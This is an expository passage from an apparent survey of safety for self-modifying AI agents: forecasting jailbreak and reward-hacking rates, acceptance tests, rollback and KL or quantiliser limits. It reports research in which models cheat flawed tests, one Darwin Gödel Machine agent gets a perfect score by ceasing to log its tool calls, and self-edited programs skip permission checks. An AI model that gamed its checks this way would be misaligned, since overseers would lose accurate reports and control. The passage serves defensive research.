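| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query | How known |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

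Jones and colleagues tried this on several Claude models with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Overall, the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, it was that close 86% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. An underestimate gives developers false reassurance. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

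The method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, an assumption that fails if attackers adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues also checked it only up to a thousandfold increase in queries, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion uses is a millionfold increase. Finally, the method predicts how often a known kind of failure will occur when an existing model is used, so designers cannot use it to predict what a training run will produce.

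### Sudden changes

Designers might try to predict the result of training by first training a smaller agent, or training for less time, and extrapolating. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, gave early evidence of how this can fail. They trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards in an Atari game and in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing. They varied the size of the agents' networks and, in some cases, how long the agents trained or how precisely they could observe and act.

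For five of the nine rewards, more capable agents did worse on the true goal. For four of those five, performance on the true goal dropped sharply at a certain network size, where the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call these switches phase transitions.

In one experiment, agents controlled a car joining a motorway. Their designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed across all the cars. Agents with smaller neural networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the other traffic. Those with larger networks learned to stop the car on the slip road, so it never reached its destination. Suppose 20 other cars travel at 90 km/h if the car stops, and all 21 travel at 80 km/h if it merges. Stopping then raises the average speed from 80 to about 86 km/h, even with the stopped car included.

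Checking whether reward correlated with the true goal would not have given designers a reliable warning. In most of the cases Pan and colleagues examined, the two were positively correlated both early in training and at the end. The researchers also tested three automatic detectors that compared an agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Each detector did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one of five tasks. But the researchers had designed the rewards to be flawed, so their five failures in nine can't be used to estimate how often real rewards go wrong.

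Behaviour can also change suddenly within one run, as in the flowerpot example. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a method that, before accepting an update, forecasts the policy it would eventually lead to. A variant that compared the policy only before and after a single step did not reliably prevent reward hacking, which suggests that designers may need to look further ahead.

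### The same recipe, different results

Even an exact repeat of a training run may not produce the same agent. A random seed is a number that determines a run's random choices, such as the initial parameters and the order of the training examples. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the seed changed a fine-tuned model's benchmark results by about twice the 3.4-percentage-point sampling error normally quoted for a test of that size.

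Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, studied how far such differences affect safety. They took models trained on 25 different collections of text, with three seeds for each collection. From each model they made two safety-trained versions, using the same safety training with different seeds, for a total of 150. They then tried 3,212 jailbreaks, prompts that wrap a harmful request in a way meant to get past a model's refusals, and compared which ones worked on each model.

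| What differed between two models | Average correlation across prompts |
|---|---|
| Only the seed of the later safety training | 0.984 |
| The seed of the initial training | 0.811 |
| The initial training text as well | 0.779 |

Two runs on the same text differed almost as much as two runs on different text. When the initial seed changed, the jailbreak template that had worked best on one model was still the best in only 27% of comparisons. Even when Chang and colleagues repeated an initial run with its original seed, the new models agreed with the original, and with each other, barely more than models with different seeds did. Tiny differences in how the hardware carries out its calculations were apparently enough to make the models diverge.

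The choice of training text explained about half of the variation in models' overall failure rates, although this estimate is very uncertain (12% to 70%). A developer could therefore learn something about a new model's overall failure rate from earlier models trained on the same text, but less about which prompts would make it fail.

None of these models was trained with rewards, but *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports a related result for models that were. Two versions of the same language model, saved at different points in its initial training, received exactly the same sample answers and random rewards but learned different things. Designers therefore could not predict the outcome even from a complete record of the answers and rewards without also knowing about the model being trained.

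### Forecasts of reward hacking

Some researchers have nevertheless tried to forecast when a model will begin to cheat. The simplest approach is to measure how often the starting model already cheats. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a test in which a small language model wrote stories about an ancient forest. The researchers secretly rewarded a different word in each run and counted the training steps until half of the stories contained it.

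| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half had it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% by step 100 and was still rising, so its rarity delayed the habit but didn't prevent it. Prime Intellect concludes that above a starting frequency of about 1%, each doubling of that frequency makes a word take off three to five steps sooner. But that rule is based on only three words, and one of them, "whisper", was in most of the stories before training began. Below 1%, starting frequency was a poor guide to timing, since "ocean" was 50% more common than "copper" but took off only one step sooner.

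The rest of the reward also affected how soon the secret word took over. In another set of runs, the model had to write about exercise under various rules, and the secret word was "silver". The word took over after 38 steps when the model earned nothing for the task unless it obeyed every rule, and after 77 steps when partial success counted and the model could keep improving. A model that keeps failing at the task itself learns mostly from whatever else earns reward, so designers who make a task stricter to prevent cheating may make the cheating start sooner.

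*SimHack* is a simulator that takes the whole training recipe into account. For each programming problem, it tracks the probabilities that the model will solve the problem, cheat or do something else. It uses a few real runs to estimate how a reward for an answer to one problem changes those probabilities for all the others. Its designers fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then tested it on eight recipes for a model with 4 billion. For each recipe, they predicted the first step at which at least half of the answers would be cheats.

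The predicted median was off by 11.3% on average. The simulator also ranked the recipes fairly well from early to late cheating, with a correlation of 0.85. For comparison, the researchers used five real runs of each recipe to predict the median of five others. The average error was 23.5%, which shows how much the timing varies between repeats. Both methods had no error on one recipe, which had a low learning rate, presumably because cheating never took over before the runs ended. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

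The researchers used the simulator's forecasts to choose four new orders in which to present the problems. In real runs, cheating became dominant 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones. Starting with the easiest problems, a common practice, tended to make cheating happen sooner. The ten small runs used less computing time than three runs of the larger model. But every recipe drew on the same pool of problems, and the researchers had planted the loopholes themselves and had a program to recognise cheating.

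In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for warning signs during training. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems with incomplete tests, which a program could cheat in three known ways, such as returning an object that compares as equal to anything. At intervals, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of cheating programs and asked whether each one was correct, whether it would pass the tests, and why. The warning score was the share of programs for which the model's answers showed a strong grasp of all three points.

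The score passed 0.35 at around step 124, and sustained cheating, meaning at least 25% of answers, began at around step 164. The score also helped predict later cheating among versions of the model that looked equally honest. Among versions that cheated less than 5% of the time, the rate 20 steps later was 5% for those with a low score, 18% for those with a middle score and 37% for those with a high score. Versions that already cheated 15% to 30% of the time but had a low score were cheating 25% of the time 20 steps later, so a high score was a worse sign than moderate cheating with a low score.

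The 40-step lead depends on a threshold that Beigi and colleagues chose after seeing the results, although they report the same order of events for nearby thresholds. The score also predicts cheating only if the loophole stays open. When the researchers switched a cheating model to a complete set of tests, its cheating fell from 40% to 3% while its score hardly changed. When they switched back, sustained cheating returned within 22 steps. A model's honest behaviour under a sound reward may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do if the reward changes.

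### Is advanced AI unpredictable in principle?

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that such work can never fully succeed. His proof is by contradiction. A superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person. If someone could accurately predict its decisions, they could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition.

The proof is weaker than it looks, because someone who couldn't have thought of a program's decision can still predict it by running a copy of the program in a simulated situation, with the same random choices. Samuel could have done this with his checkers program even after it became a better player than he was. Nobody can simulate every situation in advance, and an agent may behave differently if it can recognise the simulation, but these limits don't follow from the agent's being smarter.

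Yampolskiy also concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible, but that doesn't follow from being unable to predict particular actions. If a chess program can choose only from a list of legal moves, its programmers know it will never make an illegal one, even if they can't predict which move it will choose. Whether anyone can establish similar guarantees for a learned policy is a harder question, which involves theorems about what programs can determine about other programs.

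Yampolskiy claims less about prediction than his title suggests. He accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance, and he discusses several writers who thought more could be predicted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought much of what superintelligent systems would do could be predicted from the values of the people who built them. The physicist Michael Nielsen thought we could at least rule out whatever the laws of physics forbid. Yampolskiy also cites a study of simple simulated systems whose overall pattern was predictable even though their details were not.

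The forecasts of cheating are compatible with this modest version of his claim, since they predict rates and timing rather than individual answers. But they also suggest that the main obstacle to prediction at present is that training depends on chance and on interactions between rewards, rather than that the agent is more intelligent than its designers. A billion-parameter model that learns to put "Tuesday" in its stories, for example, is hard to predict even though it is less intelligent than they are. Designers can reduce this uncertainty with more runs and better measurements.

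More runs won't help designers predict behaviour that nobody has thought of. Jones and colleagues, Beigi and colleagues and *SimHack* all start with a named behaviour and a way to recognise it. Before the hide-and-seek experiment, OpenAI's researchers could have used similar methods to estimate when the seekers would start using ramps, but they would not have known to check for surfing on boxes.

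## Can a test on every update keep a self-modifying agent safe?

Designers who can't predict what an agent will turn into can still use an acceptance test, a check that decides whether each proposed self-modification takes effect. The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² accept edits based on how well the edited agent performs on sample tasks, while a much stricter test would require a proof.

### Rewriting only after a proof

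Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a machine that works this way. It runs two programs side by side. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, the environment and the utility function, which might be the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher generates possible rewrites along with attempted proofs, until it proves a statement of the form

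utility of switching to this rewrite now > utility of carrying on with the current code.

The machine then runs the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher. It may even replace the utility function, but only if the replacement is better according to the old one. In this respect the machine resembles Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent.

Keeping the current code includes continuing the search and adopting any better rewrite it later finds. A proof therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting for any alternative, taking into account all the later rewrites the new code will make. Schmidhuber calls this global optimality, though a better program may still exist.

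The guarantee depends on the quality of the axioms. If the robot vacuum were a Gödel machine and its utility were the weight of dust in the bin, it might correctly prove that it should start tipping over flowerpots to collect the soil. If an axiom about the house were false, a valid proof could still lead it to rewrite itself in a harmful way.

No practical system uses this test, because the proofs are too hard to find. Wu, Yin and colleagues point out in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) that the axioms can handle uncertainty, but that someone has to supply an adequate model of a complex learning system and then find a proof about it. The search is also extremely slow. Schmidhuber's initial searcher gives longer proof-writing programs a smaller share of its time, and with 10 possible instructions, a program of 30 instructions gets about one part in 10³⁰. The machine could speed up its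 searcher, but the slow version would first have to find a proof that the change was worthwhile. In *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners* (2005), Schmidhuber left open the practical question of which useful theorems to supply at the start so that the machine need not prove them from scratch.

Even unlimited computing power would not let the machine find every improvement. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must pass over some helpful rewrites. Schmidhuber thought this was no great loss because people could not do much without a proof either, but programmers routinely adopt unproved changes after testing them.

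### A program that is good only if the test rejects it

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic test can accept all the good updates and none of the bad ones if it has to work for every possible program.

They write J(p) for the true score of a program p, which may be impossible to compute. The acceptance test V looks at the current program p and a candidate q, always finishes, and returns 1 to accept or 0 to reject. Two properties would make it perfect:

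- V is sound if it accepts only improvements, so that V(p, q) = 1 implies J(q) > J(p).
- V is complete if it accepts every improvement, so that J(q) > J(p) implies V(p, q) = 1.

For the proof, let a program score 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and let it score 0 otherwise. Suppose that V is both sound and complete, and let the current program p simply output 0, so that J(p) = 0. Now write a candidate q that does the following:

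1. It runs V(p, q), the test's own procedure for judging q.
2. If the verdict is "accept", it outputs 0.
3. If the verdict is "reject", it outputs 1.

If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so V is not sound. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is a real improvement, so V is not complete. The construction needs q to contain a description of itself, and the mathematician Stephen Kleene proved that such programs exist.

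The result is close to Rice's theorem (1953), which concerns properties of what programs compute, not how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. Being better than a particular program p is a property of this kind. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem adds little to Rice's for a test that judges single candidates. They add an explicit example of a candidate that defeats the test by predicting its verdict, and several extensions.

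Replacing the test with a search procedure that has an easier job doesn't help. Instead of judging every candidate, the search only has to return one improvement if the list of proposals contains any, and it may read the code that generates the list. But the generator can make its first proposal a program that outputs 0 if the search picks it and 1 if it doesn't, and fill the rest of the list with copies of p. If the search picks the first proposal, it has picked a useless one. Otherwise, it has missed the only improvement on the list.

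A randomised test has the same limitation. Suppose a test uses coin flips, always stops, and gives the wrong verdict at most a third of the time. An ordinary program could work through every possible sequence of flips, calculate the exact probability that the test accepts, and accept whenever that probability is at least one half. That program would be a perfect test, which cannot exist. Keeping the test secret makes it harder to write a candidate that defeats it, but such a candidate still exists, and an agent that sees enough verdicts may learn to predict them.

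The theorems don't apply to a test that consults a person, because a person isn't a computable procedure in the required sense. Human review therefore remains a possible remedy, but the theorems give no evidence that people would do better.

### Time limits and the losses they hide

Real tests have time limits. Moser and colleagues show that if a test considers a limited number of candidates and runs each for a limited number of steps, it can be sound and find an improvement whenever one is among them. It does this by running every candidate and comparing the results. The self-referring candidate no longer works because it has to run the whole test first. If the limit is 1,000 steps, the test itself takes more than 1,000 steps to reach a verdict, so the candidate runs out of time and scores 0.

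The guarantee now covers only the bounded score, which counts what a program gets right within the limit. The true score also counts correct answers that arrive later. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which the two scores move in opposite directions at every step. Here is their construction for six tasks:

| Version | Right within the limit | Right but too late | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
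|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one slow correct answer and replaces another with a fast wrong one. The test accepts all three updates, and the agent ends up solving half as many tasks as it did at the start. No program in the chain refers to itself or tries to fool the test. Moser and colleagues suggest keeping a short time limit for routine tests and occasionally repeating them with a longer one. If the longer limit allows enough time for the slow answers, the original version scores 6 and the loss is obvious.

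### Safety without completeness

The impossibility theorem rules out a test that is both sound and complete, but either property alone is easy to achieve. A test that rejects every update is sound, but the agent never changes. A test that accepts only updates with a valid proof, as the Gödel machine does, is also sound if its axioms are true, and it allows some improvements. Moser and colleagues show that, for their score, such a test must miss infinitely many others. Confirming that q is better than p may require showing that p will never output 1, and running p can't show this if p never stops. The theorem therefore limits how much progress a safe test can allow, but it doesn't rule out a safe test.

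Rice's theorem is also a statement about all possible programs, and designers can restrict which ones they have to judge. The theorem is no obstacle for the chess program that can choose only legal moves, for example, because nobody has to analyse its policy to know that it will stay within the rules.

Soundness means only that each accepted update raises the score J. Designers who also want to rule out harm have to account for it in J or test for it separately.

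### Error budgets for repeated tests

Most practical tests try a candidate on a sample of tasks, so a useless edit can pass by luck. If an agent proposes 100 useless edits, each with a 5% chance of passing, and the test results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. On average, five will pass. A self-modifying agent can propose 100 edits in a few days, as AIDE² did.

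An error budget fixes a total chance of error, δ, for the agent's whole life and divides it among the tests. If designers know that there will be 100 tests and want δ = 5%, they can allow each test an error rate of 0.05%. If they don't know how many there will be, they can allow the k-th test

αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)].

This gives 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second, 0.045% for the tenth and about 0.0005% for the hundredth. The allowances never add up to more than δ, however many tests there are, because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1) and consecutive terms cancel in the sum. The chance that at least one useless edit passes is no more than the sum of the separate chances, and so at most 5%. This holds even if the result of one test affects which edit the agent proposes next. Wu and colleagues build their acceptance test on this argument. Every test has to count, including those the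 candidate fails, and restarting the system must not reset the count.

Stricter tests need more evidence. For scores between 0 and 1, Wu and colleagues give a number of trials that is enough to detect an average improvement of μ with probability 1 − β:

n = (2/μ²) · (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))².

By this formula, a single test at the 5% level needs about 53,000 trials to have a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.02, and the hundredth test under the budget needs about 126,000. If the number of trials stays the same, more good edits fail the later tests. In one of Wu and colleagues' calculations, with at most 512 trials, an edit that raised the average score by 0.10 had a 29% chance of passing at the 5% level and a 4.6% chance at the level for the tenth test.

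An ordinary test becomes unreliable if designers check the results as they come in and stop as soon as the candidate is ahead, because every look is another chance for a useless edit to pass by luck. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, and Wu and colleagues both use tests that allow any number of looks. One version works like a series of bets, starting with one unit of imaginary money and staking part of it on the candidate in every trial. With a stake of half, a win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss halves it. If the candidate is no better than the current agent, these bets don't make money on average, and the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. At the 5% level (α = 0.05), the test accepts the candidate if the money reaches 20 units, which takes at least eight wins.

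Wu and colleagues tried their test on a program for numerical integration, where they knew the exact value of every possible change. They did 2,000 runs of 40 proposals each. When passing a quick check on eight examples was enough for acceptance, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one change that did not help, and all of those runs accepted a harmful one. With a longer follow-up test and an error budget, no run accepted such a change, but the process used about nine times as many evaluations. The same follow-up test at a flat 5% level, without the error budget, also made no mistakes and used slightly fewer evaluations, so the improvement came from the longer test.

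The budget made more difference in simulations with random effects, where it cut the share of runs with a mistaken acceptance from between 3% and 4% to about 0.2%. (Even the rate without the budget was far below 99.4%, because 5% is an upper limit and the tests' actual error rates were usually much lower.) Almost all of the mistakes it prevented were edits that had no effect. It also blocked some good edits, and the agents ended with lower scores in all four simulated settings. An error budget is therefore most useful where one bad edit would do serious damage. If a mistaken edit would only waste effort, the budget may lose more by blocking good edits than it gains by preventing mistakes.

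### Small losses and tampered tests

Designers sometimes accept an update as long as it performs no more than slightly worse than the current version. These small losses can add up. If each update may lower the success rate by half a percentage point, 20 updates can lower it by ten points without any of them failing the test. Wu and colleagues trace this concern to earlier work on medical software, where the problem is known as bio-creep. Comparing each update with the original version as well as the current one would reveal the decline.

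An average can also conceal what an update breaks. Agents often edit themselves in response to failures, and a repair for those tasks may harm others that used to work. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, measure the two effects separately. If Z is the share of tasks the agent currently fails, L is what the edit adds to the overall score through those tasks, and δ is now the largest average change allowed on the others, then

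overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) · δ.

Suppose an agent fails 20% of its tasks, and an edit improves its results on those tasks enough to raise the overall score by 8 points. If scores on the other 80% change by at most 5 points on average, they can lower the overall score by at most 4 points, so the edit gains at least 4. The test then subtracts an allowance for sampling error and accepts the edit only if the result is still positive. With high probability, the guaranteed gains add up over successive updates.

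The rule eventually stops accepting edits. With the same 5-point limit and an allowance of 3 points for error, no edit can reliably pass once the agent succeeds at about 92% of its tasks, because the possible gain is too small to cover the possible loss. Cai and colleagues describe another rule that measures each candidate's actual losses and can accept edits beyond that point, but it also needs more and more evidence as the remaining gains shrink.

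All these guarantees assume that the agent can't alter the test. Wu and colleagues keep the evaluator, the test data and the record of the budget out of the agent's reach. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a self-editing agent restricted in the same way, with a separate check that accepts only edits to permitted files. These restrictions matter because an agent may otherwise undermine the test, as the one in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment did when it got a perfect score by no longer recording its tool calls.

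The guarantees also assume that the tasks come from the same source before and after an update. A self-modifying agent may change the tasks it meets, for example by choosing which problems to work on. Sengupta notes that the agent then has no guarantee, though learning won't necessarily fail, and leaves open whether the guarantees still hold.

### When the rules change after the test

An update can also pass a sound test and become unsafe later. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, using small programs that had to check for permission before acting. Language models repeatedly edited the programs to reduce the resources they used. Checking permission used 12 units, while looking up the version number of a permission record and acting used 1 unit each. Ten permitted actions therefore used 130 units if the program checked permission every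 time, but about 32 if it checked once, remembered the answer, and rechecked only when the version number changed.

The program that checked permissions less often passed every test. The researchers then introduced delegated permission, in which one record depends on another further up a chain. Withdrawing the upper permission did not change the lower one's version number, so the program kept acting on permission it no longer had. The original program, which checked every time, was still correct.

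In the main experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 edited programs within two existing search systems, one of which used parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The experiment covered 48 histories, each a series of edits from one starting program. A new permission rule took effect after the eighth edit, and the tests expanded to cover it. When the system used scores it had stored earlier to choose which program to run, 22 of the 48 histories still had an unsafe program in use after 100 edits. All 22 came from GPT-5.6 Sol, and in every case the archive contained a correct program. In one history, a program from the third edit had a stored score of 0.108, though it scored zero on the new tests. Correct programs from the ninth and thirteenth edits were available, but the system never chose them.

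The researchers then took the same histories at the twentieth edit and rescored every stored program on the current tests before continuing. The table compares the results after 60 edits. The independent tests used longer chains of delegation and combined requests in new ways. Neither the editing models nor the selection process had access to these tests.

| Scores used for selection | Unsafe, original tests | Fully correct, original tests | Unsafe, independent tests | Fully correct, independent tests |
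|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 22 of 48 | 7 | 25 of 48 | 6 |
| Refreshed | 0 of 48 | 48 | 3 of 48 | 43 |

Refreshing the scores removed all the unsafe programs that the original tests could detect, but not those with faults the tests had missed. One of the three remaining programs stored a separate answer for each request but only one version number for all of them. After permissions changed, checking request A updated the version number, and the program then treated its old answer for request B as current. The original tests never mixed requests in the order needed to expose this fault.

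A related experiment with 72 histories separated the choice of which program the model should edit next from the choice of which program should run. Retesting only the program to be edited did not reduce the number of unsafe programs in use, but retesting the program to be run removed them all on the original tests, even when the model was still editing an unsafe one.

### When every candidate fails

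Rejecting a bad update leaves the current program running, which is dangerous if that program is unsafe. Zhang and colleagues found this problem even when the permission rules stayed the same. They gave GPT and Sonnet 42 programs that had already failed, and each model proposed two replacements for every program. Both of GPT's replacements failed the tests in 6 cases, and both of Sonnet's failed in 8. In all 14 cases, a system that kept the current program went on running unsafe code, while one that switched back to the original program was safe.

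An unsafe program can stay in use for a long time. In a larger set of 198 histories, the researchers counted 346 rounds in which an unsafe program was still running after full testing had begun. In every one of those rounds, the tests had rejected the running program and both proposed replacements. Of these rounds, 345 involved Qwen3 Coder, the weakest of the three editing models at repairing such faults. A better editor would reduce the time an unsafe program stays in use, but the system still needs a rule for what to run when the tests reject every option.

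The simplest rule is rollback, or returning to an earlier version. Schmidhuber's 1994 learner used a form of it when it undid edits that reward had not justified. But an earlier version that passed its tests can still be unsafe. In the experiment with 72 histories, the last program to pass all the old tests was unsafe under the new rule in 20 of the histories. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend validated rollback, which retests earlier versions on the current tests, runs one that passes, and pauses the agent if none does.

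A test of the pause introduced a requirement that made every stored program wrong, including the original. Editing produced a correct replacement within one round in 23 of 24 histories and took two rounds in the other. In that history, a system that kept the rejected program ran unsafe code for a round, while a system with the pause did nothing until the repair was ready.

Which program a model edits can affect how quickly it finds a repair. The models that had produced 42 failed programs had six rounds to repair them. They left 14 unsafe when they edited the failed code and 1 when they edited the original code. GPT and Sonnet repaired almost all 42 either way.

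Self-improvement still made programs cheaper to run with these safeguards in place. Zhang and colleagues followed 288 histories under each of several rules, all starting from correct programs. With no fallback and only half the tests in use for the first three rounds, the final programs cost 61% less to run than the originals on average, but 65 of the 288 were unsafe. With validated rollback, or with all the tests in use from the start, every final program was fully correct and the saving was still about 43%. A guard that blocked each unauthorised action as it happened also prevented all the unsafe behaviour, but 35 of the guarded programs failed to do some of their authorised work.

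Those savings don't include the cost of testing. When the agent ran only one batch of work between revisions, the tests cost more than the improvements saved. With 100 batches between revisions, validated rollback reduced the total cost by about 35%.

All of these histories began with a correct program, and the researchers had written down exactly which actions were allowed. Developers of more general agents often have neither advantage. If the first version already has a fault that the tests don't cover, validated rollback may restore that version as if it were safe.

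## Can designers limit how far an agent may change?

Designers can limit the size of any change, as well as using acceptance tests to judge what it achieves, so that the agent stays close to behaviour they have already examined. For language models, they usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

### The KL penalty

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If the trained policy gives answer y the probability π(y) and the starting model gives it p₀(y), the divergence is

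KL(π‖p₀) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / p₀(y) ).

The divergence is the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become, averaged over the answers the trained policy gives. If a model starts out choosing evenly between two answers and training shifts it to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.37 nats. Training maximises average reward minus β times the divergence, where β is the strength of the penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty as a way to limit reward hacking.

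Because the divergence is an average, a huge change in a rare event adds little to it. Suppose the starting model does something disastrous in one answer in a million. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out the divergence when a policy makes one event more common and otherwise behaves as before. If the event's probability rises from q to α, the divergence is

α · ln(α/q) + (1 − α) · ln((1 − α)/(1 − q)).

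When q is one in a million, this reaches 1 nat at an α of about 9.5%. The disaster is then 95,000 times more likely, but the logarithm of that factor is only 11.5, and it has a weight of only 9.5% in the average.

Experiments with imperfect graders suggest that ordinary penalties don't reliably prevent reward hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports on an 8-billion-parameter model rewarded by another language model acting as judge. A stronger judge found similar reward hacking at every penalty weight tried, from 0 to 0.1. Golechha and colleagues tried three weights (0, 0.005 and 0.02), and their models also learned to cheat with most of them.

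*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) examines training with a checker that passes or fails each answer and a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best policy under that penalty multiplies the probability of every passing answer to a question by the same factor. If 10% of the starting model's passing answers to that question are wrong, 10% are still wrong afterwards, however strong the penalty. Real training doesn't reach that policy exactly. In an experiment with 64 multiplication problems, the share of passing answers that were wrong started at about 13%. It fell to 2.5% when each wrong answer passed on only one problem, and averaged 16% when the same wrong answer passed on all of them, though individual runs ranged from 2% to 56%. Holding the model to its starting mix of right and wrong answers would have prevented the decreases as well as the increases.

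The KL penalty also slows training. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that some developers have recently dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards. They propose penalising the size of the policy gradient instead, which steers training towards policies whose reward barely changes when the parameters change slightly. They argue that policies exploiting an error in the reward are often more sensitive to such changes. Their method beat a KL penalty in several experiments, including one where a language model judged mathematics answers. They don't show that it prevents exploits whose reward is also stable under small parameter changes. A robot vacuum that reliably earns full reward by tipping over flowerpots might be an example.

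Even a weak penalty lets designers monitor the divergence. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failed training runs, describes runs in which reward and divergence rise steadily while scores on separate tests fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. It recommends a β of at least 0.001, or stopping training earlier.

How badly a KL limit can fail depends on how large the reward's mistakes can be. Kwa and colleagues prove that if extreme mistakes are common enough (a "heavy-tailed" error), a policy can earn unlimited reward with almost no divergence while being no more useful than the starting model. It can do this by very rarely giving an answer with an enormous mistaken score. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, weakening the penalty raises true quality. Two open reward models they examined looked light-tailed. Inserting the highest-scoring text they could find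 into 1% of answers would have used more than 13 nats of divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. A pass-or-fail reward avoids this problem because no single mistake can be worth more than a pass.

### Capping the ratio

Designers can be stricter about rare events by using the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio π(y)/p₀(y) instead of its logarithm, then subtracts 1. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) applies it to the situations an agent visits. This matters because a small change in an agent's actions can take it into quite new situations, as when a car learns to wait on the slip road forever. In test environments from Pan and colleagues' work on flawed rewards, limiting the situations visited gave better true performance than the usual limit on actions.

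A cap on the ratio is even stricter because it applies to each answer separately. The table shows how far the probability of a one-in-a-million event can rise under each limit.

| Limit on the trained policy | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of 10 nats | 76% |
| KL divergence of 1 nat | 9.5% |
| KL divergence of 0.1 nats | 1.2% |
| Chi-squared divergence of 1 | 0.1% |
| No answer more than 100 times likelier than before | 0.01% |

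The cap of 100 allows an average change of up to 4.6 nats, far more than the one-nat limit, but keeps the disaster about a thousand times rarer.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent that obeys such a cap, called a quantiliser. It ranks the actions of a base policy, such as an imitation of a person, by expected utility. It keeps the highest-ranked actions that together make up 1% of the base policy's choices, then picks one at random in proportion to how often the base policy takes it. No action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was under the base policy, so the quantiliser's expected harm is at most 100 times the base policy's, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports. This holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee achieves higher expected utility.

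The guarantee is useful only if the base policy rarely does harm. The robot vacuum in the earlier three-action example tipped the flowerpot on 1% of evenings, and this earned the most reward, so a quantiliser that kept the top 1% would tip it every evening. Keeping the top 10% would reduce this to one evening in ten. *When to use quantilization* states the method's assumption that teachers may leave some failures out of a reward, but not the mistakes they often make themselves.

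Caps also weaken over repeated choices. Suppose a disaster requires three actions in a row, each with a probability of one in a hundred under the base policy. The whole sequence has a probability of one in a million, but a quantiliser that can make each action up to 100 times more likely could make the disaster certain. Taylor found that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games.

Both kinds of limit can block good behaviour because they restrict rare behaviour whether or not it is harmful. Move 37 had a probability of one in 10,000 in human play, so a cap of 100 times the human probability would have let AlphaGo choose it at most 1% of the time. A KL limit would have to allow 9.2 nats in that position for AlphaGo to play the move reliably, and the same allowance would let the probability of a one-in-a-million blunder rise to about 71%. Behaviour outside the starting model's effective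 support is even harder to reach under either limit.

### When the starting model only imitates people

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a language model is a poor anchor for limiting an agent's change because it only predicts what people do. If people would never take a certain action, limited evidence can't rule that action out, so a model that imitates them gives it a small probability. The agent's policy can then take the action while staying close to the model, even though its divergence from the people themselves would be infinite.

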